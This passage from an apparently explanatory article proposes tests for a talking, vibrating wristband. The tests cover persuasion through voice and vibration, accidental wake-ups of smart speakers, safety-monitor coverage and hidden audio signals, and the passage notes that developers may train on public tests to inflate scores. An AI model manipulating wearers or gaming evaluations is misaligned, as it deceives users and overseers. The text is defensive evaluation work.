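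### An example: a talking, vibrating wristband

Suppose a company wants to release a wristband that answers questions, reads out medication reminders and vibrates. The woman with the two tablets might wear it at home while her brother sits nearby. The limits in the last column are illustrations, not published standards.

| Output | Receiver | Test | Measure | Result that would hold up release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
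| Spoken offer of a paid service | Wearer | Same words in the usual voice or a neutral one | Share who accept | A rise of 10 points is within the 95% range |
| Vibration during a choice | Wearer | Same buzz after "No" or before the question | Share whose final answer is "Yes" | A rise of 10 points is within the 95% range |
| Medication reminder at the private volume setting | Bystander | Listeners sit one metre and three metres away | Share who can name the medicine | Any listener three metres away can name it |
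| Ordinary spoken answers | Other devices | Play 300 answers near popular smart speakers | Accidental wake-ups and actions | Any purchase, message or unlocked door |
| Speech and vibration | Safety monitor | Play unsafe examples, some unsafe only in tone or timing | Share caught, delay and false alarms | More than 10% missed, or no access to vibration |
| Recorded sound | Anyone with a copy | Run watermark detectors and look for other signals | Expected watermark and unexplained signals | Watermark missing, or a signal nobody can explain |

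In the vibration test, the company should count the final answers of everyone in both groups, unlike the published table for *Dark Haptics*.

The test with other devices needs more than 300 answers if the wristband will speak often. If 1% of answers triggered an action, 300 of them would reveal the problem about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Someone who hears 20 answers a day would encounter a fault that occurs in 1% of answers about once every five days. Testing for a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers, or a little over eight hours of playback at ten seconds each.

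### Whether the tests are worth the cost

The best argument against this plan is that words probably matter more than delivery. UK AISI found that persuasiveness increased most with prompting and further training after a model's initial training, both of which largely affect what the model says. A company with a limited budget might reduce manipulation more by testing text thoroughly than by following this plan.

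That is a good reason to test the words first, but the sound is still worth testing because it may matter more for small purchases than for political opinions. Many of the checks are also inexpensive. For example, giving a safety monitor the vibration log requires no participants.

Trials with people are slower than automated tests, but large trials are possible. The political persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues included 91,000 conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Gausen says her team at UK AISI has studied nearly 100,000 people. Vibration is harder to test online because motors differ between phones, so a company may need to send participants the device being tested.

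Developers wouldn't need to repeat a trial for every software update. They could run automated comparisons each time and start a new trial only if the voice, the vibration patterns or their timing had changed noticeably. The comparisons should cover sound because a small update to an end-to-end model could unintentionally change how it speaks.

Outsiders can't repeat companies' safety evaluations on new models unless the companies release them, so He and colleagues want them made public. But Kang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also use their benchmark to find where systems fail. Developers may also train on public tests and get misleadingly good scores, so NIST's new programme keeps its test data from them.

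The risk of publishing a test depends on what it contains. UK AISI released all of its questions about whether a system is an AI, and those questions would be of little use to an attacker. If a test uses recordings that make devices obey hidden commands, developers could publish the method, the scoring rules and harmless examples, and leave the recordings with a trusted evaluator.

### What to test first

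A proportionate order would put cheap tests and serious consequences first:

1. Before any release, list and record the outputs, give the safety monitor access to them, and require confirmation for actions such as payments.
2. For each new version, compare deliveries automatically, have people listen to a sample, and check whether ordinary answers trigger other devices.
3. Run a trial with people if the product sells things, gives advice on health or money, offers companionship, or serves people who depend on sound or touch. Include vibration only if it accompanies a choice.
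4. Check the expected watermark in every version, but search more widely for hidden data only if there is a specific reason, such as an unexplained signal.
5. Test combinations of senses last, apart from quick checks such as matching lips to speech.

Heat and smell don't yet justify trials of persuasion. For a heated wearable, the more urgent test is whether it can burn someone.
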